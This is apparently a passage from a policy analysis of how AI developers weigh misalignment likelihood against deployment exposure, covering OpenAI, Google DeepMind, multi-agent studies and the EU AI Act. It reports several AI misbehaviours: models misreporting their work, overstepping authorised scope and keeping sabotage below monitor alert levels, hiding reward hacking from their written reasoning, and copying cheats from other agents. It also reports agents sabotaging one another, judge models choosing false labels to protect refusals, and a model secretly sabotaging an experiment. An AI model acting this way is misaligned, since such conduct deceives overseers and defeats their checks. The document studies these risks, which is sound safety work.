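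Monitors do much better when they also have access to the model's actions. In the hacking exercise with a planted target, a monitor with full access caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told the model to secretly sabotage copies of its own services, a sensitive monitor with full access missed almost nothing. But the production system pages the security team only for alerts it rates as urgent enough, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes kept its sabotage below that level. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide complex reasoning inside innocent text, so misbehaviour on tasks that require long reasoning should remain easier to catch.

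Weaker monitoring can cancel the benefit of better behaviour. In the working formula, if p halves and u doubles, the expected harm stays the same. OpenAI says the better alignment results made it confident enough to release the model anyway. It regards alignment as the main protection in a release this large and monitoring as an additional layer.

That ordering is sensible because no monitor catches everything. But OpenAI's argument is partly circular, since some of the evidence for better alignment came from reading the model's reasoning. The tests that scored actions, such as the one with the automatic reviewer, provide more independent support for OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI says it will not accept a further fall in monitorability beyond a limit, which the card does not specify, unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new settings.

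### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report, on September 28, that the company had cancelled the release. According to its article, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had regressed in two areas and was not reliable enough to release safely.

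One problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was deception, as the model was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done. The other was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model would continue with a task without asking the user, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

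OpenAI based this decision on propensity. Jain's explanation does not depend on the model having become more dangerous in an attacker's hands. The decision also fits OpenAI's promise, made after the GPT-4o update, to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. This time the company had tests for the relevant fault and held back a product because of the results.

Capability still affected how well a model had to behave. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had written that models with such cyber abilities need a very high standard of alignment. This is a sound way to combine the two questions, because the acceptable rate of misbehaviour should fall as the possible damage grows.

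It is harder to say how high the standard should be. In OpenAI's test of honesty in coding, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A successor could therefore misrepresent its work twice as often as GPT-6 Astra and still do so only about half as often as a model that OpenAI had already sold to the public. The public accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra's regressions give no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was in that position. If it was, shelving it may look excessive, but a developer that accepts the old misbehaviour rate is probably accepting more misbehaviour overall, because each new model tends to get more work and more trust than the last.

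It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's staff continued to use GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026) summarises the Journal as saying that OpenAI would investigate the failures, strengthen its monitoring and use the same base model for further research. A base model is the stage before the training that shapes much of a model's behaviour, so this plan does not show whether staff still used the finished version. This matters because cancelling a launch does not limit what a model can access inside the company.

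### Would narrower permissions have been enough?

OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra with fewer permissions. It had just restricted GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills to selected users, and it limits its own staff's use of a new model before making it widely available to them as a coding agent. A version that could only chat, or could read files but not change them, would have had few opportunities to overstep its authority and would still have offered the better writing to people who wanted it.

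This option looks better on expected harm alone. A regression might double or triple p, while removing write access could reduce the harm per misaligned action by a factor of hundreds. As with models A and B, a worse-behaved model behind a narrow interface can easily have lower expected harm than a better-behaved one that controls a company's servers.

But narrower permissions do little about deception. A chatbot with no other access can still mislead people by wrongly reporting that it has checked a source. False reports also weaken safeguards that depend on people, such as approval steps, because a user who approves the next step relies on the model's report of the previous one. At Replit, the agent falsely stated that a rollback would not work, which could have led the user to lose the data.

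The restrictions would also have had to stay in place, but customers tend to loosen them over time. GPT-6 Astra had already given a helper more permissions than its task required, and GPT-6.1 Astra was worse at staying within the authority it was given. OpenAI would have needed to enforce the limits in its own software for every customer. In Codex, this would have removed much of the reason to use the model, because its value there was finishing long tasks without help.

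OpenAI was also already selling a good alternative, so the only benefit of releasing the new version, as with the GPT-4o update, was its advantage over the existing one. A chat-only release would have offered somewhat better writing from a less honest model, and OpenAI would have had to maintain and monitor another configuration. Withholding the model from the public therefore seems reasonable, mainly because of the deception. If its only fault had been a tendency to overstep its authority, releasing a version with firmly limited tools would have been better.

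Inside the company, narrower permissions are more attractive, because researchers need to use a faulty model to find out what is wrong with it. They can do this on a system with fake data and no outside connection. After incidents with the long-running model that got past the scanner, OpenAI paused internal deployment, rebuilt the safeguards and added tests based on those incidents.

### The rules by the time of GPT-6.2 Astra

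By the time OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (recorded in the blogger thezvi's *AI #195*), it had changed several of the procedures around its models. On September 28, the day the Journal reported the cancellation, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework for them and admitted that AI developers would find it hard to be as rigorous as those industries. On November 9 it introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

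OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out the company's current rules for three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. For internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that training takes place without an internet connection and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It also reports that, for research workloads, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so.

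The order suits what a developer knows at each stage. Nobody has measured the behaviour of a model that is still in training, so it makes sense to rely on limits on what it can reach. Staff get access after tests have given some idea of the misalignment likelihood. Once the public has access, so many people use the model that even rare failures happen often, and the safeguards have to work without an OpenAI employee watching.

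The 35 seconds start only when a person or system gives the order to stop. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, and gave staff up to another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds. A fast stop is most useful against something like the Hugging Face attack, which lasted days, while the lack of an internet connection protects against damage that happens too quickly for anyone to react.

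These rules would have limited what GPT-6.1 Astra could do during training, but they would not have made it more honest. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra alone does not prove that OpenAI corrected the two faults in its training. A model can meet a release standard because it behaves better, because its safeguards have improved, or because it has access to less. Determining which applies would require comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with both earlier models on the same tests of honesty and of staying within authorised scope, using the tools and permissions that customers give it.

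## Google DeepMind's framework and Gemini 4 Argon: when a measured rate misleads

Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind uses capability to decide which models need a closer look, and considers a model's behaviour and reach later. Google released Gemini 4 Argon under this policy in October 2026. The Argon safety report describes an accident in a smaller training run. As that run went on, the written reasoning of the model being trained showed fewer signs of cheating, while its finished work showed more.

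### The levels

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, has two kinds of threshold. A Critical Capability Level is the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm if Google took no precautions. A Tracked Capability Level, new in this version, is a lower threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels to flag models that might reach a critical level before their next assessment.

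| Level | Condition | Hazard or exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (critical, plus a tracked level) | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Hazard |
| Cyber (critical) | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Hazard |
| Harmful manipulation (critical, exploratory) | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough to add severe expected harm | Hazard |
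| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Understands its own deployment and can get round basic oversight, so that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | Hazard |
| AI research: acceleration (critical) | People have used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | Both |
| AI research: automation (critical) | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a similar cost | Hazard |

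The acceleration level is the only one that depends on what people have done with a model. A very capable model that nobody used for research could not reach it. The level also comes late, because a model reaches it only after AI progress has sped up.

Misalignment has no critical level of its own. Version 3.1 of the framework merged it with AI research, and the stealth level is only tracked, not critical. A model that reaches none of the levels counts as an acceptable risk for deployment, regardless of how many people use it or what they connect it to. Google has other safety practices for less severe harms, but the sycophantic GPT-4o would presumably have passed under this policy alone.

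### When Google needs a safety case

Google requires a safety case only for models that have reached a critical capability level, and it requires the case before external launch. The requirement therefore depends on both hazard (the level) and exposure (the launch). For a small trial with trusted testers, Google may skip the capability assessment if its reviewers would accept the risk even from a model that had reached such a level.

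Google does not require a safety case for internal use at the misuse levels, because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for its own staff. It does require one for "high-risk" internal deployment at the two research levels. Google defines high-risk deployment by what employees use the model for, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating AI research. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, September 2025) had described the internal trigger as large-scale deployment. Purpose is probably the better test, since ten agents that can rewrite security systems may be more dangerous than ten thousand that summarise documents. But scale still matters, and the new definition omits it.

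A model that can evade oversight therefore doesn't need a safety case unless it has also reached a critical level. It does need a *residual risk assessment*, Google's judgement of how much risk remains once safeguards are in place. In this assessment, Google weighs the scope of the deployment, the model's propensities and any past incidents. Google notes that small, private deployments may pose much less risk than large, public ones. This is true of misuse but not of agents with wide permissions inside the company, so the separate rule for high-risk internal use is needed.

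Google repeats the full capability assessment for a new version only if the model's abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. Giving an unchanged model wider permissions does not trigger a new assessment, though monitoring after launch may lead Google to revise its view of the risk.

Google's own reviewers decide what level of risk is acceptable. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but calls the new governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

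### Gemini 4 Argon

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model on September 30 as suited to coding, office work and cyber defence. The Israeli news site ynet reported that Google at first limited access to security experts and selected partners (Ginzburg, 2026, *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, "Google unveils a new AI model but is in no hurry to release it to the public"). On October 13 Kavukcuoglu opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. The number of users therefore played a part in the release, but giving defenders a head start mainly addresses misuse, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview, and does little about an agent that oversteps its instructions.

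Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. Parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. Based on these findings, Argon had reached neither research level, so those levels did not require a safety case for its internal use, regardless of the permissions Google's staff gave it.

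That conclusion depends heavily on what counts as a substantial acceleration. AI can contribute a great deal to progress that continues at its usual pace. But if Google decided that progress had accelerated substantially, the same model with the same permissions would need a safety case.

Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in Google's tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. The first result is reassuring about obvious sabotage, but a model may recognise a test. Even if 300 independent trials showed no sabotage, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about 1% by the rule of three. The second result deserves at least as much weight because the behaviour arose without anyone trying to provoke it.

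### The penalty that fell on the reasoning

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to write a sorting program might write one that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Developers penalise such shortcuts when they find them. In the run that Dragan and Popa describe, such a penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could then avoid the penalty either by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

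Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the key figures from Google's report. During training, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

The figures come from one small training run that was not part of any production model, so they don't describe Gemini 4 Argon or anything else Google's customers use. In a similar run, where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It doesn't show that the model meant to hide anything, because training can make a kind of sentence rarer without the model planning to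 deceive.

### What happens to the estimate of p

Suppose a developer estimates p, the chance that an action is misaligned, by having a monitor read the reasoning and count the shortcuts it finds there. If s is the share of shortcuts that the model takes silently, even a perfect reader will arrive at

measured p = true p × (1 − s)

In Google's run, 1 − s fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. The measured rate would have dropped by 28% even if the model had kept cheating as often as before.

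The model probably cheated more often. The table starts from an invented figure of 1,000 shortcuts and assumes their number grew by 26%, in line with the signs in the solutions.

| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 | Up 26% |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 | Down 10% |
| Taken silently | 112 | 459 | About four times as many |

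The perfect reader would report a 10% improvement in a model that had become 26% worse. A cruder monitor that counted suspicious words would report a 61% improvement. The two estimates may differ because the model used fewer suspicious words even when it mentioned a shortcut, or because the signs in the solutions give an imperfect count.

The 61% fall is in a count of words, so it does not show that openly discussed shortcuts fell by the same share. If they had, the 888 would have become about 346 and the total about 545, and the penalty would have nearly halved the cheating. The evidence from the solutions points against such a reduction.

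### How a release gate could go wrong

Suppose, in another invented case, that a developer gives a model more work whenever its measured misalignment rate falls, keeping expected harm constant by that measure. A 61% fall would let the model take about 2.6 times as many actions. If the true rate had instead risen by 26%, expected harm before safeguards would be about 3.2 times its earlier level.

The result is worse if the main safeguard is a monitor that also reads the reasoning. If the monitor stops every shortcut the model mentions and none of the ones it doesn't, the unprevented fraction, u, rises from 11.2% to 36.4%. With 2.6 times the work, the harm that gets through is more than ten times what it was. The model's failure to mention some shortcuts both lowered the estimate of p and weakened the safeguard, so a developer who counts the low estimate and the monitor as two separate reasons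 for confidence is relying on only one.

At the stealth level, Google can accept a deployment if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the propensities that would make misalignment dangerous. Evidence of low propensity can also justify weaker safeguards. Both rules are sensible if the evidence is sound, but Google's example of an extra safeguard for risky internal use is monitoring the model's reasoning. If Google also used that reasoning to estimate propensity, one fault could undermine both the estimate and the safeguard.

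A developer that knows s can correct the estimate. At the end of its run, Google would have had to multiply the measured rate by 1/0.636, or about 1.6. But s changes during training, so the developer must remeasure it for each model by checking finished work against the reasoning. This check works for a program that prints its expected answers, but it is much harder for a slightly dishonest summary, whose dishonesty may not show in the result.

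The run also helps estimate, roughly, how much of the fall in serious flags that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra could be due to its reasoning revealing less than its predecessor's. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags and GPT-6 Astra received 34. A loss of visibility as large as the one in Google's run would have reduced Sol's count to about 52, so some of the improvement would remain, though the two cases may not be alike.

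### What Google does with the lesson

Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The drawback is that it has to leave some undesirable reasoning uncorrected. A developer that sees a model write "I'll just fake the test result" will want to train the model to stop writing such sentences, but the developer found out about the faking by reading that sentence.

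A model's written reasoning can be incomplete even if training leaves it alone. At the start of Google's run, the model already failed to mention one shortcut in nine. OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) have since reported, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes, and that models which predict text better can do more without writing their reasoning down. They expect that monitoring models by reading their reasoning will become harder as models become more intelligent.

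Google DeepMind's safety team is preparing for the possibility that it will no longer be able to monitor models through their reasoning. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), it writes that it would then probably rely on *AI control*, meaning safeguards designed to work even if the model is trying to defeat them. The team has already built monitors into agents that Google uses internally.

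### The case for capability thresholds

The accident is a good argument for starting with capability. Getting a model to do something once shows that it is able to, but no number of clean runs can show that it lacks the inclination. The measured inclination can also vary widely with the instructions or, as here, with how the developer looks for it.

Inability also persists in settings the developer doesn't control. If a model cannot write a working attack on a well-defended system, it still can't when customers connect it to new tools or a thief copies the weights. It therefore makes sense to set a threshold that doesn't depend on those settings.

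In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues apply this argument to scheming, in which a model knowingly and covertly pursues an aim its developer did not intend. They test two kinds of reasoning that they believe scheming requires, stealth and situational awareness, which also appear in the name of Google's tracked level. If a model is too weak at both to cause severe harm by scheming, the developer can rule out that harm without estimating how likely the model is to scheme.

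But this protection lasts only while models stay below the threshold. GPT-6 Astra had already reached OpenAI's highest cyber level at release, so the company had to base its release decision on behaviour, safeguards and access. Developers will be in that position more often as models improve.

Testers can also miss a capability that nobody has thought to measure. One example is a model's control over its written reasoning, which is directly relevant to stealth. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro's control is unusually strong, still stronger than any current model's, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark did not yet exist.

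Capability thresholds are still the best way to decide which models need a full assessment first, but they are a poor guide to how widely to release a model that falls below them, because a model doesn't need exceptional skill to cause an ordinary accident like the one at PocketOS. Google could keep its levels and add a trigger based on use, such as a large increase in the number of agents that can change Google's own systems. It controls those permissions and could count them from its records, without relying on what the models write about themselves.

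## Teams of agents: when the setting changes the behaviour

The working formula multiplies p, the chance that an action is misaligned, by the number of actions and the harm each one could do. A developer can apply a p measured in tests to a deployment only if p stays roughly the same there. The main objection to separating likelihood from exposure is that p often changes, because a model can behave differently once it has new tools, new work or other agents around it.

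Some earlier cases also suggested that the setting affects behaviour. In AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, one extra instruction cut the rate of attacks on outside targets thirtyfold. A developer can put that instruction in every prompt, but conditions are harder to keep constant in a team of agents, because each agent's work becomes part of what the others see. Adding agents can therefore change the conditions for all of them.

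### Cheating on an impossible test

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Vaid ran 17 experiments and preregistered each one, fixing its design, sample size and analysis in advance. They involved six frontier models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and 20,111 agents. (An agent that worked for several rounds counts once per round.)

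Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade changing the tests, bypassing them, or writing code for particular test inputs. An agent that found the task impossible could write "ABORT" and explain why. Honest agents either submitted correct code that failed or reported the fault. Cheating agents broke the rules to pass the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer it expected. Software flagged likely cheats, and language models checked the flags without being told which condition each agent had been in.

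Some agents worked alone, while others could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most of these experiments, an automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so the check accepted the cheats and rejected the correct programs.

The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
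|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents (working alone) | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A record with a cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| In a network of 256, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
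| In a network of 256, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

The 94% and 4% appear to come from live teams. Agents that saw only honest work were in teams where nobody had cheated yet, perhaps because their problem made cheating harder, so differences between problems may explain some of the gap. Vaid avoided this in another experiment by planting the record that agents saw. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58% and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 44% to 96%.

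In the network experiment, each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that were always honest. On the first of two problems, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. Cheating can therefore spread even when no label marks it as approved.

Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may act as permission, or may simply show the agent a method that works. Agents copied an identical cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted, which is good evidence for permission. But about a third of agents cheated even after a reviewer had rejected the cheat. This suggests that the method matters too, since the cheat had passed and every correct solution had failed.

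The difference matters for workspace design. If permission fully explained the spread, a reliable reviewer would stop it, but a method stays visible until somebody removes it from the record. Vaid did not test removal. Warnings from honest agents helped, but their effect depended on what the record showed. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82% copied an accepted one.

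An agent's history also affected its behaviour. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

### How far the results carry over

Every task was a programming problem that no agent could pass honestly. Agents at work do get impossible tasks, but most of their tasks are possible, so the 94% is not a forecast for ordinary teams. The choice of problem mattered a great deal even within the study, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second network problem. The results also rely heavily on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which accounts for about 80% of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

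Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, so those experiments don't show how often one would arise on its own. Cheating did arise on its own in the live teams and at Google DeepMind. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One of them discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good technique found the fraudulent proofs.

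The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also exchanged messages on a message board, and the undesired behaviour seems to have spread among them. But Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is unclear how strong this effect is. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents that read the messages may have been the ones most inclined to misbehave. Vaid's planted records rule out that explanation for the experiments, but nobody has ruled it out for the July attack.

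### Agents with conflicting orders

Agents can also interfere with one another without copying anything. Anthropic's August risk report includes an episode in which Mythos 5 agents in a shared workspace stopped one another's processes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a controlled experiment on this kind of conflict, inspired by behaviour the company had seen in deployment.

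Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. Agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

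With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But Mythos 5 sometimes locked the other agents out before making peace, so a test that recorded only the ending would miss the damage. In a test with only one agent, there would have been no conflict to observe.

The harm per action can also depend on the number of agents. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents sharing a system with limited bandwidth flooded it by submitting requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, they submitted 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. A single agent checking a queue that often would be a nuisance, but the damage came from many agents making the same choice, which copies of one model are especially likely to do.

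### A judge that considers the consequences

A change of setting can alter a model's behaviour even when it works alone. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, asked models to judge 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order on ethical grounds. Each model had to label whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant".

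The researchers kept the transcripts fixed and changed what they told the judge about how its labels would be used. In one version, transcripts marked "non-compliant" would go into training as bad examples, so future models would learn to refuse less. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 74.4% of the time. When the researchers instead said that transcripts marked "compliant" would be the bad examples, the error rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. In some cases, the judge wrote in its reasoning that Sonnet had refused, then chose the false label to protect that behaviour.

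How a label is used is part of the judge's exposure, because it determines what the label can affect. The result is therefore an unusually direct example of exposure changing propensity. It also complicates the rest of the formula, since developers use models as judges both to estimate p and to catch misbehaviour. A judge that labels accurately in a trial might label less accurately once its labels affect the next model.

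The error rates are a poor guide to ordinary labelling, because Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and picked transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. The change within each Claude model is the sounder finding. Four models from other companies had error rates between 1.1% and 14.4% under the first version. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%. However, the model then gave no usable label in about three quarters of calls, mostly because it refused to choose, which a monitoring system can at least detect.

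### The formula as a sum over settings

The formula can accommodate all this if each setting has its own terms:

expected harm = Σₛ (Nₛ × pₛ × hₛ × uₛ)

Σₛ means the sum over every setting s. A setting includes the tools, the instructions, the task and whatever the agent can see of other agents' work. Nₛ is the number of consequential actions in that setting, and pₛ is the chance that an action in that setting is misaligned. The harm per misaligned action and the fraction that safeguards fail to prevent also have their own values in each setting.

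As an illustration, suppose a company runs 100 agents on tasks like those in Vaid's networks. A developer who had tested the agents only among honest neighbours would use the 2% rate and predict 2 cheats. If half of the agents have a cheating neighbour, the prediction is

50 × 2% + 50 × 44% = 1 + 22 = 23 cheats

Both predictions are about the same agents with the same permissions. The first prediction is wrong because it applies a rate from one setting to both settings.

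This example takes the number of agents with a cheating neighbour as given, but that number depends on how many agents cheat. Suppose, in a simplified version, that each agent sees the latest work of six others chosen at random, and that the rates stay at 2% and 44%. If a share c of the agents cheats in one round, the share that cheats in the next is

2% + 42% × (1 − (1 − c)⁶)

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of the six cheated. Starting from 2%, the rate rises to 7%, 16%, 30% and 39% in successive rounds and levels off at about 42%. If each agent sees the work of only one other, the rate levels off between 3% and 4%. On these assumptions, changing who can read whose work changes the same model's cheating rate more than tenfold.

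Results like these show that a single misalignment score for a model is inadequate if it doesn't specify the setting. Someone who read "7%" in a system card would learn almost nothing about how a team with a shared record would behave. The objection is right about that, and it applies to many of the rates that developers publish.

Likelihood and exposure are still distinct. A developer can replace the model within one setting and see whether the behaviour changes. When a cheat labelled as accepted was visible, GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always cheated and Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and that difference is due to the models. A developer can also keep the model and change the setting, for example by removing the accepted label. These repairs have different drawbacks, and the developer has to choose between them when making a release decision. The distinction remains useful as long as the tests match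 the intended deployment.

Even a ranking of models may hold only for the setting in which it was measured. Vaid notes that a study by Hu and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid tested different models, so the two results do not contradict each other, but a company could not safely conclude from Vaid's figures that Claude models in general resist this influence.

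A developer can measure the misalignment rate, pₛ, in each of the few settings it means to offer, and enforce limits that keep the model out of the others. Measuring it in every possible setting would be impractical. Ten features that can each be on or off, such as web access or a shared record, give 1,024 settings. To show by the rule of three that the rate is below 1% in each, a developer would need 300 trials per setting with no misalignment, or about 307,000 in all.

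### Settings nobody tested

Those limits won't hold everywhere. Customers connect new tools, and people widen permissions as they come to trust a model, as happened with the coding agents. So some actions will take place in settings that nobody foresaw, for which the developer has no estimate of pₛ. The developer can still restrict what an agent could damage there and how many actions it could take before someone checks. The severity-only rule from aircraft software makes sense for this part of the sum. Under that rule, the developer assumes that the model will misbehave and judges whether the result would be tolerable.

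A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, even if the laboratory has copied a customer's tools, instructions and team structure exactly. For example, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores. According to thezvi, this model cheated on impossible coding tasks, but significantly less when the prompt described the exercise as a test for reward hacking. In its reasoning, it often explained that the desired behaviour in the test was not to cheat. Before the extra training, the description had made no significant difference.

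Thezvi also objects to Anthropic treating misalignment that appears only in particular contexts as less dangerous, because one such context could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. Making tests more like the deployment would help only if the model mistook them for the deployment itself.

A model that recognises a test may look worse than it is. In the incidents covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a belief that the targets were fake may have made attacks more likely. In a simulated AI laboratory, Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. It wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of the runs, and sabotaged 7 of those 12 and 4 of the other 8. These are too few runs to tell whether the suspicion made a difference. A developer therefore can't correct for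 recognition by adding a margin to the measured rate of misbehaviour, because the error may go either way.

Monitoring real work partly avoids this problem, and Anthropic put the most weight on this kind of evidence for Mythos Preview. A small pilot on low-stakes tasks is a sensible way to collect it, but the pilot has to copy the structure of the eventual team. A company that planned a large team with a shared record but tried out a few agents separately would be measuring the equivalent of Vaid's 7%.

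## Laws and proposals: what triggers a duty

In the earlier cases, each company decided how much weight to give a model's reach. A law has to tie its duties to facts a regulator can check, such as how much computing power a developer used in training, what people use a system for, or how many customers it has. Whether a legal duty increases with exposure depends on which of these facts triggers it.

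Suppose an unchanged model goes from 1,000 users to 100 million. If each user gives it as much work as before, N in the working formula rises 100,000-fold. Moving the same model from answering questions in a chat window to running a company's business systems unattended raises h and probably u. Either change gives the developer good reason to reassess the model, but the law may not require a reassessment.

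### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose models. AI systems are finished products, such as a recruitment program, and many of them run on general-purpose models.

The Act sorts systems by use. It bans a few uses and lists others as high-risk, including screening job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness and keeping critical infrastructure safe. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks and design the system so that people can oversee it, and the organisations that use it also have duties. A model that ranks job applicants is therefore subject to stricter rules than a more capable one that writes poems. These rules respond mainly to one part of exposure, the system's purpose.

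Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as toys.

General-purpose models can be used for almost anything, so the EU AI Act classifies them mainly by capability. Under Article 51, a model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the provider can argue that its model is an exception.

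A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that training sets) for each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24

which is just below the line. Twice as much text would put it well above. Regulators like this trigger because a developer knows the figure before release and no model can deliberately do badly on it. But compute only approximates capability, and better training methods get more capability from the same amount. It is also no guide to how the model behaves or where people will use it.

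The European Commission can designate a model below the EU AI Act's compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model above it, based on the criteria in Annex XIII. Most of these criteria describe the model itself, such as its size, training data and benchmark results. Others cover its autonomy, the tools it can access, its number of registered end-users and its reach in the EU market. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

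The figure of 10,000 business customers is the clearest exposure threshold in any of these laws, but it has little practical effect. The Commission considers it when deciding whether to designate a model, but reaching it does not trigger designation automatically. The leading models already exceed the compute threshold, so reaching 10,000 business customers makes no legal difference for them.

### Accepting a risk under the Code of Practice

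Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to do so, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Providers may instead show compliance by other means.

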